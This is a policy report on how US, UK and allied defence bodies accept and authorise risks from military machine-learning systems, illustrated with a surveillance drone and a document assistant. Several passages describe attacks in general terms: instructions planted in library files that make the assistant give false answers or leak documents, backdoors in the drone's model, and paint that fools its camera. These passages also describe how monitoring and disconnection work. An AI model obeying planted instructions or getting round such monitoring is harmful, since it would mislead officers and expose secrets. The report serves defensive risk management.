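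|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An engineering instruction from DoD (2020) specifies who may accept each level of risk. The programme manager accepts low and medium risks. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts serious ones. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a service such as the Army, or to the equivalent for the whole department. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

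The standard generally treats "improbable" as less than one in a million, and each programme must write down any numerical definitions it uses. Suppose the drone programme sets the boundary between "remote" and "occasional" at one in 1,000 over a drone's life. In that time, a drone films 2,000 buses and its model falsely labels one in 200 of them as a troop carrier, giving 10 false labels. If one false label in 12,500 leads to a deadly strike, the chance of a strike is 10/12,500 = 0.0008. This is below one in 1,000, so the probability is remote. A catastrophic risk with a remote probability is classed as serious, and a programme executive officer may accept it.

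If the model instead mislabels one bus in 125, there are 16 false labels and the chance rises to 0.00128. That puts the probability in the "occasional" category and makes the risk high, so the decision moves up to the component acquisition executive. Testers would struggle to tell these error rates apart. In a test with 1,000 buses, they would expect five errors at the lower rate and eight at the higher one. But a model with the lower rate would make eight or more errors in about 13% of tests that size.

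The assistant might overstate a crane's lifting capacity, causing the crane to drop a $2 million vehicle with nobody nearby, which would count as a critical loss. If assessors put the chance at one in 1,100, the risk is medium and the programme manager can accept it. If they put it at one in 900, the risk is serious and the decision goes up a rank. A programme manager who wants to keep the decision therefore has a reason to prefer the lower estimate. A simple safeguard would be to send the decision to the higher rank whenever the range of plausible estimates spans both risk levels.

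The standard also ranks precautions. Designers should eliminate a hazard if they can, and rely on procedures and training only when better measures are not feasible. For catastrophic and critical hazards, the standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone. Having analysts check the drone's labels is a procedure, so it should not be the only protection for the people on the bus.

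### Whether methods for accidents suit attacks

MIL-STD-882E covers mishaps, defined as events that cause unintentional harm. A drone strike on a bus after an ordinary labelling error clearly qualifies. If an enemy caused the error on purpose, the harm is unintentional only from the drone owners' point of view. The theft of a document fits the standard even less well, because its measure of financial loss includes repairs, clean-up, injuries and liabilities, but not the value of a secret. DoD handles cybersecurity separately, through an authorising official.

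Assessors estimate the probability of accidents from how often they have happened, but this works poorly for attacks because an enemy chooses when to attack. Suppose it costs $200,000 to develop a pattern that hides a launcher from the drone half the time, and the enemy can use it only once. The attack is worthwhile only if hiding the launcher is worth more than $400,000. That may be unlikely in peacetime and almost certain on the first day of a war. The probability of attack could then rise from nearly zero to nearly one overnight with no change to the drone, and a thousand earlier flights without an attack would not help assessors predict it.

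Copies of a model can also fail together. Take 100 drones that each have a 1% chance of failing in a battle. If worn parts cause the failures, one drone fails on average, and the chance that more than five fail is about one in 2,000. If a flaw in their shared model causes them, the average is still one, but all 100 drones fail in one battle out of 100. An assessment of a single drone gives a 1% chance of failure in both cases.

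HSE believes that judgements about gross disproportion should take into account that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that each kill one. The military has a stronger reason to treat one large loss as worse than many small ones, because a commander can work around one blind drone but perhaps not 100. If 100 unit commanders each accept a 1% risk to their own drone, nobody has accepted the risk of losing the whole fleet. The official responsible for all the drones should decide whether to accept it. Using two different models would limit the damage, except from attacks that work on both.

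Risk matrices have faults even for accidents. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that they can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one, and that they can be worse than useless when the most severe events are also the rarest. The US matrix can also rate a smaller risk higher. With the same line at one in 1,000, a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million is rated serious, because the loss is catastrophic and the probability is remote. The expected loss is $100. A nine-in-10,000 chance of losing $9 million is rated only medium, because the probability is still remote but the loss is critical. Its expected loss is $8,100, which is 81 times as much.

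Broad categories also hide differences in severity. The US standard classes both one death and 300 deaths as catastrophic, while the MOD matrix at least separates a single death from several.

### Scoring the attacker

Defenders of these methods can reply that most of the process still works when the cause is an attack rather than an accident. Assessors can still estimate severity, prefer design changes to procedures, and refer bigger risks to more senior people. Probability is the weak part, but assessors can replace it with a judgement of what resources the enemy would need for an attack, how many opportunities it has, and what it would gain.

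Attackers can plant instructions with little effort and easily repeat the attack, so assessors should treat it as likely if the assistant has access to anything valuable. A backdoor in the drone's model offers the enemy fewer opportunities, but the gain could be very large.

These scores are still partly guesses, since nobody can measure an enemy's intentions. But red-team results make the cost of mounting an attack a better basis for a rating than the number of past attacks.

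Breier and colleagues made an early attempt at a method designed for ML in 2020. They list the attacker's motive, skill and equipment among the things to consider, but their formula scores only the defender's controls. Assessors give each control a weight *W* for how much it contributes to, say, an asset's integrity, and a score *S* from 0 to 1 for how well the organisation has put it in place. The protection score is

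$$P = \sum_i W_i S_i$$

with weights that add up to 1. If signed training data, encrypted model weights and a second sensor each count for a third of the drone's integrity, and only the sensor is missing, the drone scores 0.67. An enemy with the right paint would go straight for the gap, so the average is misleading. The framework does let organisations set a minimum for each control, which would expose the missing sensor.

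The framework is more useful for planning budgets. On its cost curve, raising a control's score from 0.7 to 1.0 accounts for almost half of the control's full cost, so several good controls may be cheaper than one perfect one. The assessor still has to judge whether the risk is low enough.

### Who bears the risk

The person who accepts a risk is rarely the one who suffers if the decision turns out badly. The US standard gives troops and analysts some protection by requiring the users' representative to be of equal rank to the accepting official, but civilians in areas where a drone operates have no such representative. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023) connects Change 1 with the department's plan to reduce civilian harm, but recognising that harm in a standard protects civilians less than giving someone the power to object.

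Allies are in a similar position. In a joint US programme, officials of the lead service or agency accept the risk for everyone. A foreign battalion that relies on the drone's labels may never learn which risks those officials accepted.

An attacker who takes control of the assistant may also use it to reach connected systems that belong to other headquarters. Even a precaution can move risk to someone else. Running the drone's model on a shared ground server keeps the weights out of enemy hands, but an intruder on that server could then blind every drone that uses it. If the transferred risk comes from the same hazard, HSE advises organisations to subtract it from the precaution's benefit. When most of the harm would fall outside the signer's own organisation, the decision should go to someone responsible for both sides, or at least require the agreement of those exposed.

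### Reasons to sign too readily or too rarely

An official whose job is to deliver a system has an incentive to accept its risks. The official benefits quickly from finishing on time, while a backdoor may cause damage years later, when a successor is in charge.

US reforms are increasing this pressure. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace programme executive officers, and that each would be "the single accountable official" (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Air Force made the change on July 4, 2026 and gave the new executives authority over most of their programmes' major decisions (AFACPO, 2026, *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*). An Air Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that these executives answered for results without directly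 controlling essential functions such as staffing, contracting and airworthiness.

An executive who also controls the safety specialists may hear fewer objections before accepting a risk, although it is fair to give people control over what they answer for.

Officials can be too cautious as well. The UK Government's *Managing your risk appetite* cites a concern that public-sector rewards emphasise failure over success and so encourage excessive risk aversion. Investigators will ask who approved an assistant that leaked war plans, but they are much less likely to ask who delayed the drone's model, even if the delay caused analysts to miss a launcher.

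Whether officials face more pressure to sign or to refuse depends on the organisation. In the US Department of Defense, the pressure to sign is probably stronger, given the 30-day target for new commercial models and the cuts to the independent test office. A specialist who doesn't report to the signer could add a written opinion to each decision. Officials should also record refusals and their expected drawbacks, so that reviewers can find excessive caution as well as recklessness.

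### What the acceptance record should contain

MIL-STD-882E requires programmes to record each hazard, its risk before and after precautions, the evidence that the precautions work, and every acceptance decision. The government must keep the details of the accepted system for as long as the system exists. If later experience shows that a risk is higher or lower than estimated, the appropriate official has to accept it again. The standard's minimum list of what to record does not include an expiry date for each acceptance, but an ML system needs one because estimates of its risk can quickly go out of date.

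| Part of the record | Surveillance drone | Document assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One model version and camera, in daylight over farmland | One model version, with port surveys and manuals but no movement orders |
| Evidence | 300 separate encounters and a six-week red-team attack | Tests of permissions and attacks with planted files |
| Remaining risk | An enemy with the weights may hide launchers from the camera | A planted file may cause false answers about cranes |
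| Conditions | The radar works and analysts watch 2% of unmarked video | An officer approves every outgoing message |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner after new weights or the loss of a drone | Six months, or sooner after a new model, tool or data source |
| Owner | A named official who can ground the drones | A named official who can disconnect the assistant |

The conditions should be checkable. "Analysts will remain vigilant" is too vague to check, but a weekly count of the unmarked video they watched would show whether they are doing the work. The record should also name the people who would bear the harm and include any specialist's objections.

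The owner has to be one person, since the members of a committee can share the blame until none of them feels responsible. That person also needs the power to stop the system. When they change jobs, their successor should either read and sign the record or take the system out of service.

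## How does the US military authorise machine learning systems?

In the US Department of Defense (DoD), an authorising official decides whether a system may run on the department's networks and is accountable for its remaining cybersecurity risk. The official's approval is called an Authorization to Operate (ATO). Systems obtain an ATO through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which DoD (2022) established in an instruction covering all its systems. In July 2025, DoD (2025) published the second version of its guide to applying the RMF to AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*. A separate standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers accidents.

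### Seven steps for the document assistant

The framework's steps are prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. Suppose a headquarters wants to put the document assistant on a secret network. To prepare, it names an owner, finds out who the authorising official is and lists the information the assistant will handle, including the library, the officers' questions, the model's answers and the logs. The staff also have to consider what the files reveal in combination, because a hundred port surveys may each be harmless but together show where the army expects to land.

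The staff then categorise the system by rating the harm from a loss of each of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. If the assistant can read movement orders, confidentiality is high. Integrity may be high too, because a wrong answer about a bridge could kill a tank's crew. Availability could be low if officers can go back to a keyword search. The ratings measure harm, not likelihood, which suits deliberate attacks.

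An assistant's output may also be more sensitive than any document it has processed. The tailoring guide therefore recommends examining a system's outputs and reconsidering its category at least every time the system comes up for reauthorisation.

In the third step, the staff use the ratings to get a starting list of controls from a government catalogue. These include least privilege and tainting, which means planting marked data in a system so that its owners can recognise the data if it leaks. The staff may add or drop controls to suit the system, but they must record each change in a security plan.

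Engineers put the controls in place in the fourth step, and assessors check them in the fifth. The authorising official then receives the security plan, the assessors' findings and a Plan of Action and Milestones, which lists known weaknesses and the deadlines for addressing them. The official can authorise the assistant, authorise it with conditions or refuse. If the assistant goes into service, staff monitor it and review its controls at least once a year.

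### A full approval for the host, a lighter check for the model

The department's main change for ML is to treat the model and its host differently. The host, which the guide calls the infrastructure layer, needs an ATO. It consists of the computers, storage, networks and security tools used to run the model. The model goes through a lighter process called Assess Only, in which staff check it against the relevant controls and add the results to the host's file. The results should include where the model came from, how its developers trained it, and the findings of scans and security tests. The authorising official then judges the host and model together.

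The model can use some of the host's protections, such as login checks and encryption. A commercial cloud may already have a provisional authorisation from the Defense Information Systems Agency, and the headquarters' official can build on that. If the assistant exchanges information with a system outside its approved boundary, such as a separate mail system, the owners of the two systems need a written agreement on what the assistant may do there, partly so that network defenders don't mistake it for an intruder.

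According to the guide, adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new ATO. This is convenient when models change quickly. If an ATO lasts three years and the supplier releases a new model every two months, 18 models could run under one approval. This approach also encourages the headquarters to put its main protections in the host. But staff may judge each change to be minor even if the last model is far more capable than the first. A change in the level of risk should lead to a new authorisation, but the authorising official decides whether one is necessary.

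The guide also states that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. This division works less well for ML than for a payroll program, where security staff and accountants look for different faults. A successful attack on an ML system may look like an ordinary mistake. If an enemy plants a false crane capacity in the library, the assistant gives a wrong answer without setting off a security alarm. The headquarters needs to decide in advance who investigates wrong answers, or the security staff and the model's developers may each leave them to the other.

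### From known attacks to controls

To help staff choose controls, the guide draws on ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The attacks come from real incidents and from demonstrations by red teams. For each stage, such as development or use, the guide lists threats and the controls for the host and the model.

The guide matches controls to threats only loosely. For systems in use, it lists 23 items under threats, including evasion, theft of the model and flooding the system with junk data. Its response to all of them is one general paragraph about securing the environment and a list of more than 100 controls. A reader can't tell which of those controls would stop a hidden instruction in a crane survey. The guide mentions "injection attacks" but not prompt injection, which is a serious omission for anyone approving a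 document assistant. It does describe the list of controls as a starting point and leaves the staff to choose from it.

Some of the entries are useful for the drone, including those on attackers who train a substitute model, obtain the full model or can alter the physical scene. As a weapon system or a small computer in the field, the drone may follow a slightly different route to approval, but its model still goes through Assess Only. The guide also requires units to destroy a model's weights and data when they retire a system. This won't help if a drone comes down on the enemy's side, so the authorising official should treat the loss of the weights as likely from the start.

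### When nobody can fix the flaw

If scans turn up a serious flaw, the staff should fix it and test the model again. If they can't fix it before deployment, the authorising official can either refuse to authorise the system or explain in the Plan of Action and Milestones why using it is justified, and note the remaining risk.

This procedure is poorly suited to prompt injection. Scanners detect catalogued flaws in particular programs, so they may miss vulnerability to prompt injection, which is common to language models. If a red team reports the problem, someone has to enter it in a plan designed for problems with an end date. The guide requires staff to ensure that unmitigated risks from departures from the control list are "tracked and closed", but nobody can honestly promise a date for closing this one. Staff might mark it as closed after installing a filter, even though the weakness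 remains.

A better entry would state that a planted sentence may still take control of the model. It could then list tasks that people can finish, such as removing the assistant's access to mail by March and separating untrusted text by June. It could also include quarterly tests in which a red team plants files, and a date for the official to decide again.

The length of an approval matters because small risks add up. Suppose that planted files have a 0.5% chance of causing a leak each month. The chance of at least one leak during a three-year ATO is

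$$1 - 0.995^{36} \approx 17\%$$

For a six-month ATO it is about 3%. Renewing the shorter ATO five times leads to the same total, but the official can stop at each renewal.

The guide lets each organisation set its own tolerance for AI risk, within the department's wider policies. It also warns that adapting the controls does not free organisations to accept "unmanageable risks", but it doesn't define the term. So one headquarters could decide that prompt injection is manageable because its assistant can't send messages, while another could refuse the same assistant because nobody knows how to remove the weakness.

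The first interpretation makes more sense, since the second would rule out every language model that reads outside files. Under the first, a risk would be manageable if the organisation can limit the damage, notice an attack and shut the system down in time. Monitoring is essential to this, yet the guide lets officials accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system if they document their reasons and get an exception to policy. Such an exception would be hard to justify for an assistant that handles secrets.

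Local freedom also causes problems when organisations share networks or reuse one another's approvals. The department encourages this reuse, which it calls reciprocity, to avoid repeating tests. A headquarters that reuses an approval should check whether the evidence fits its own use. For example, tests of an assistant that reads only manuals show little about the danger of letting it read movement orders.

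### The 2025 construct and the older framework

In September 2025 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department criticised the RMF for relying too much on "static checklists and manual processes" (Department of War, 2025). The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Developers are supposed to include security from the design phase. During onboarding, staff connect the system to automated monitoring, and during operations they follow its condition on live dashboards.

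Continuous monitoring could detect failed controls much sooner. If a control fails at a random time and staff check it only at an annual review, the failure goes unnoticed for six months on average. Automated checks might find it the same day. Shery Thomas, an IT officer at Navy Installations Command, said the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of "a three-year approval process", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense*.

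However, the dashboards can show only what somebody has arranged to measure. They can easily show that a server lacks a patch or that someone has changed the weights file, but they will reveal a hidden instruction in a contractor's survey only if the assistant's logs feed into them and somebody has decided what counts as suspicious behaviour.

According to a chart of DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a watch officer at the organisation that monitors a system has the power to disconnect it. This is valuable for an assistant that could leak many documents in an hour while the authorising official is asleep. But the watch officer may not know which operations depend on the assistant, so the headquarters should tell the monitoring team in advance what it would lose if the assistant were disconnected.

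The department's own chart of the construct still contains all seven RMF steps, although MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported that the construct replaces the RMF. Prepare, categorise and select belong to the design phase, and each later phase contains one of the other four steps. In its list of principles, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets*, the department still promises training for "RMF practitioners".

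Officials also still treated the RMF as the process in force. In the first half of 2026, Aaron Bishop, the department's chief information security officer, told a conference "I hate it the way it is today" and promised reform over the coming months (GovConWire, *DOW Preparing Major Overhaul of Cybersecurity Compliance Process, CISO Says*, 2026). Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, said an overhaul of the RMF and the ATO process was under way (GovCIO Media & Research, *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*). In August 2026, *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) still described the RMF as the framework that governs ATOs.

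The department does not seem to have announced a finished replacement since then. For now, a headquarters that wants the document assistant still has to complete the seven steps and get an ATO, but there is more pressure to automate the checks and keep them running.

### A voluntary guide to scoring risk

DoD has also published a voluntary guide to scoring AI risks more broadly, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)*. It states that its questions are neither a pass-or-fail test nor an ATO. Staff list a system's social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks, and score each by its probability and consequences. They then choose precautions and score the risks again.

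In the guide's example, a likely event with extreme consequences scores 12, and the score falls to 4 if precautions make the event very unlikely. These scores are consistent with multiplying likelihood by severity, each rated from 1 to 4. The decision maker sets the limits, and in one of the guide's examples, every risk must score below 6.

The scale is too coarse for rare disasters. "Very unlikely" covers everything up to about 20%, so an extreme event scores 4, which is below 6, whether its chance is 1% or 20%. At 21%, the event becomes "unlikely" and, if the scores are products, its score rises to 8.

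The guide handles connected systems better. If one AI system influences another, staff add part of the first system's score to the second's:

$$F_2' = F_2 + sF_1$$

Here *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the two systems' total scores in one category, such as technological risk, and *s* is the strength of the influence. Suppose the assistant scores 5, the search tool that feeds it scores 7, and the influence is 30%. The assistant's new score is then 5 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.1. The 30% is a guess, but to do the calculation staff at least have to ask what the assistant depends on.

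It is unclear whether anyone still uses the guide. It remains on the department's Responsible AI website, but DoD's *Risk Management*, the AI office's list of resources, includes the RMF instruction and NIST's AI framework and omits the guide, though this doesn't prove that the department has dropped it. The guide also refers to climate change as a national security priority, which was the previous administration's policy. Authorising officials could still use the idea of scoring dependencies, but they are not required to.

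### What Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act

The defence act for 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, contains two main provisions on AI security. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a cybersecurity policy for all ML systems in the defence department, and U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that will also bind suppliers.

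| Requirement | Section | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for the whole department | 1512 | June 16, 2026 |
| Report to Congress on current security and its gaps | 1512 | August 31, 2026 |
| Update to Congress on the framework | 1513 | June 16, 2026 |
| The framework itself | 1513 | None in the act |
| New contract rules for suppliers | 1513 | None in the act |

Section 1512 names prompt injection, which the tailoring guide does not. It also lists jailbreaks, data leakage, tampering with models, copying them through their outputs, supply-chain attacks and malicious code hidden in model files. The policy must also cover testing, monitoring and staff training. The list omits evasion attacks, such as painting a launcher to fool a drone, even though they have an obvious military use. The department can add them because the list is not exhaustive.

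The report to Congress must also assess the risks of AI software that staff use without authorisation, and of models from foreign countries of concern. Section 1532 of the same act already forbids the department to use or buy AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but allows waivers for purposes such as research (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Section 1533 creates a team to write common standards for assessing models. If those standards are specific enough, they could reduce the differences between organisations that now set their own risk tolerance.

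Section 1513 applies to anyone with a contract or other agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host its ML systems. The department must change its purchasing rules, or do something similar, so that these suppliers follow the framework. The framework covers weights, source code, training data and the software that tests a model. A firm that labels photographs for the drone's main contractor may have no agreement with the department, so these duties might not apply to it unless the new rules make the contractor pass them on.

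Suppliers' duties should be proportional to the harm that would result if someone stole or tampered with the system. A program that sorts maintenance requests would need modest protection, while the department must give priority to the most capable models, which foreign intelligence services want most. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to what the government's own national security systems have. This is a sensible way to spend limited money, but it depends on judging a model's importance correctly. The drone's model, for example, is small and cheap, but would be very useful to an enemy who stole it.

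Congress also told the department to weigh the cost of slowing AI development and deployment against the security benefits of any new requirement. Because this is an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, it is more lenient than the British ALARP test. Suppliers can estimate the cost of a delay much more easily than officials can estimate the value of preventing a theft. The act reduces this imbalance a little by asking the department to make the trade-offs transparent where feasible.

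The act doesn't require the department to publish the policy, the report or the update, so Congress may know whether the department met the deadlines long before the public does. A related public document, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), is an instruction in force since September 8 that includes rules for writing software with AI. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and that a person must approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and significant datasets they used. Organisations must set risk requirements for each use of AI and keep checking its performance. These requirements would help with the assistant, but the instruction is mainly about managing software and is much narrower than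 the policy Section 1512 describes.

### Unfinished foundations

Congress wanted the department to build the Section 1513 framework onto existing schemes where feasible, and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' security. In July 2026 the department halted CMMC's second phase, which would have required certificates from outside assessors, according to *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (Wakeman, 2026). Small and medium-sized firms had complained about the cost.

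SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department is relying on contractors' self-assessments and government-led evaluations during the pause. A task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). If the department writes the AI requirements before it finishes these reforms, it may have to revise them. Self-assessment is a weak check on a company that holds valuable weights, because the company may not know that an intruder has copied them.

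In August 2025 NIST proposed more specific help in the form of control overlays. Each overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of controls to one kind of system, so that organisations don't have to start from the full list. There would be separate overlays for generative AI (such as language-model assistants), predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The generative AI overlay would suit the document assistant, and the predictive one would suit the drone's model. Under Section 1513, the department must draw on NIST's 800 series of publications, which includes the general catalogue.

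A good overlay for assistants would save the headquarters much of the work in the third step of the RMF. It could also link prompt injection to the few controls that limit its damage. The authorising official would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

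## How do the United Kingdom and other allies decide?

In Britain, the approval a military AI system needs depends on how serious its remaining risk is, and the most serious cases can go to a minister. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) sets out the rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936. The MOD promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but no newer version seems to be public. The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, isn't available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for MOD project teams.

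The directive would apply to the drone because it covers software that recognises objects in surveillance. The document assistant is a harder case because the directive leaves out common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, when the risk from their output is low. An assistant that drafts a leave policy might be exempt, but one that tells an officer which bridge can carry a tank should not be. Staff could start asking the same tool riskier questions without anyone installing new software, and the MOD might not notice. Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that a Freedom of Information request showed the ministry does not centrally track this use and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates.

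### Who answers for the risk in Britain

Each major organisation in the MOD must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The organisation's board must also send a yearly statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check, to the second permanent secretary, one of the department's most senior civil servants. By October 2025, 17 organisations, including the Army and the maker of Britain's nuclear warheads, had named a RAISO, according to MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

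These officers set up the process but don't usually accept the risk of individual systems themselves. The 2025 report calls their role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". Each project's senior responsible owner deals with most risks and passes the larger ones upwards. However, when a system moves from one organisation to another, the directive requires the receiving RAISO to understand and accept the risk of using it. If the drone failed after the developers handed it to the Army, it might therefore be unclear whether the RAISO or the project's owner should answer for it.

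The directive sets the level of approval by rating impact and likelihood together:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A committee for the whole department, such as the one that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

The MOD calls these ethical risk ratings, but its ethical principles include reliability, which covers security. Teams rate the residual risk assuming that the controls are in place and work as intended. This is a weak assumption when an enemy is trying to defeat the controls. Suppose the assistant's owners expect officers to stop 95% of improper outgoing messages, and so rate the risk of a leak as moderate. If busy officers stop only half, ten times as many messages get out as the owners assumed, but the moderate rating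 has already kept the decision within the organisation. A red team should test the main controls before anyone uses them to justify a lower rating.

### How much risk is acceptable

JSP 936 sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. It advises designers to reduce the ways an adversary could attack the AI as far as is "reasonably practicable", which extends the language of ALARP from safety to security. This is only recommended practice (a "should" in the directive), but telling the risk owner about every known vulnerability that remains is mandatory (a "must").

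Teams may also argue that an AI system is acceptable if it performs at least as well overall as whatever it replaces. This is a sensible minimum for ordinary errors, but an overall comparison can hide a new weakness. Suppose analysts and the drone's model each miss 5 of 50 launchers. The analysts' misses are scattered, while the model misses all five launchers of one type. If the enemy finds out and sends only that type, the model will perform worse than the analysts.

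The directive forbids adopting AI for a job, whatever the benefit, if the team can't gather enough evidence that the system will behave acceptably and the resulting risk is too great. If a system already in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

### Secure by Design and the required analyses

Under the MOD's older practice, a separate accreditor approved a computer system before it went into service. In 2023 the department began replacing this with Secure by Design, which makes the project's own senior owner accountable for security from first design to disposal. JSP 936 applies this approach to AI, with continuous monitoring and improvement. The approach encourages teams to think about security before they choose a model, but it also means the person under pressure to deliver the system judges whether it is secure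 enough.

JSP 936 requires every security analysis to cover conventional hacking, misleading inputs that cause wrong outputs, and poisoned training data. This includes deceptive paint and orange squares on roofs for the drone, and a false crane capacity in a survey for the assistant. The wording fits prompt injection less well, because a planted sentence can make an assistant send a message as well as give a wrong answer. JSP 936 doesn't name prompt injection, so a team could complete the required analysis and still overlook the assistant's most pressing weakness.

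The directive has stricter rules than the American tailoring guide for models that contain secrets. A model built with classified data must have at least the same classification as the data, and its developers must consider a higher one if the combined data reveal more than any single item. This applies even if nobody has shown that the model leaks. If the drone's developers train its model on secret photographs, they must treat the weights as secret, which is another reason to use less sensitive pictures.

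The rule makes retrieval a better choice than training for the assistant. If a commercial model only searches a secret library, its weights need no higher classification, because it has not learned from the documents. The library, the prompts and the logs do need the higher classification. If engineers fine-tune the model on secret reports, every copy of it becomes secret, so fewer people can test it and it is harder to share with an ally.

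### An end state that the MOD has not reached

The cover note to JSP 936 describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This approach is honest about gaps in compliance, but the directive sets no general deadline for finishing those plans.

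Some requirements may remain impossible to meet. For example, teams must document the origin of all the data used to train and test a model, including third-party data, but this isn't realistic for a commercial language model. The MOD would have to manage the missing records as an additional risk or do without such models.

In its 2025 report, the MOD described its use of responsible AI practices as "at a formative stage". More than half of its organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. All the RAISOs identified a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem, and some relied on specialists who helped alongside their main jobs. The MOD concluded that its oversight matched its level of AI activity. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the report doesn't give the number of systems at each risk rating or the number of projects officials refused.

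Independent researchers were less positive. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with officials and companies, held between August and October 2025. Assurance here means gathering evidence about whether a system works as intended and communicating it to decision-makers. Interviewees praised "pockets of excellence" in defence testing but called AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". One said colleagues saw it as less valuable than "running toward delivery".

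The MOD doesn't have enough staff, secure computers or realistic test sites to do all this work itself, so it needs outside help. But no scheme certifies the companies that offer it, and officials struggle to tell good ones from bad. Some buyers may assume that anything the department has bought has already passed these checks. These findings come from fifteen interviews across defence, intelligence and policing, which can't show how common each problem is, but the MOD's own report also describes the skills shortage.

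The Defence AI Centre has since produced a handbook, summarised in Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, that offers templates for model cards and system cards. A model card records a model's purpose, performance and limits. A system card covers the surrounding software and risks, so it would be the natural place to record that the assistant can read movement orders and send mail. The handbook also tells teams to repeat their checks throughout a system's life. However, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, the MOD has not yet turned its monitoring duties into concrete contract terms. A supplier may refuse to provide data that its contract doesn't mention.

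The rules may soon change. MOD's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (June 2026) promises a new strategic approach and further work on the legal and ethical framework. MOD also wants to explore, with AISI, how to test any model from any supplier quickly. Critics doubt that the safeguards are keeping up. Overton's *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026) objects to secrecy and reliance on contractors, while Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing and more openness. JSP 936 already requires testing, so the more urgent need is probably for people and test sites to carry it out.

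### European, NATO and Australian approaches

The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper, written by experts from ministries, industry and universities, proposes a common way to buy AI but is not binding. Before approving a detailed design, the ministry and supplier would list the risks and link each one to measurable properties from a set of 45. They would add precautions, and testers would later measure the same properties to see whether the precautions had worked. The ministry would then decide whether to accept the remaining risks. Agreeing on the measurements early stops a supplier from choosing ones that make the finished product look good.

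EDA's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) suggests collecting pictures in varied light and testing the model on blurred images to address the risk that training data differ from real conditions. The white paper gives surprisingly little weight to deception, though. It calls painting tanks pink "a very remote concern" while autonomous vehicles still struggle to drive cross-country without GPS. That may be true of those vehicles, but object-recognition models were already helping to find targets, and decoys had drawn Russian missiles in Ukraine in 2022.

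NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The principles give allies a shared vocabulary but don't set acceptable error rates, such as how many launchers a drone may miss. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard in 2023, and the MOD said in November 2024 that it was still in development. No finished standard seems to be public. A British minister's October 2026 list of the country's international work on military AI, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), included NATO's approach to responsible use but no certificate.

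Australia exempted its defence portfolio from the government-wide AI policy it introduced in 2024. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, published in 2021 by researchers working with the defence department, included a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan for more complex projects, but it was not official policy. A more recent article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, argues that published doctrine still doesn't specify the standard a commander must meet when ordering a strike that AI has recommended. Without that standard, an officer who acts on the drone's label can't know in advance how much checking is enough.

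### The EU's military exemption

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose rather than the kind of organisation, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army.

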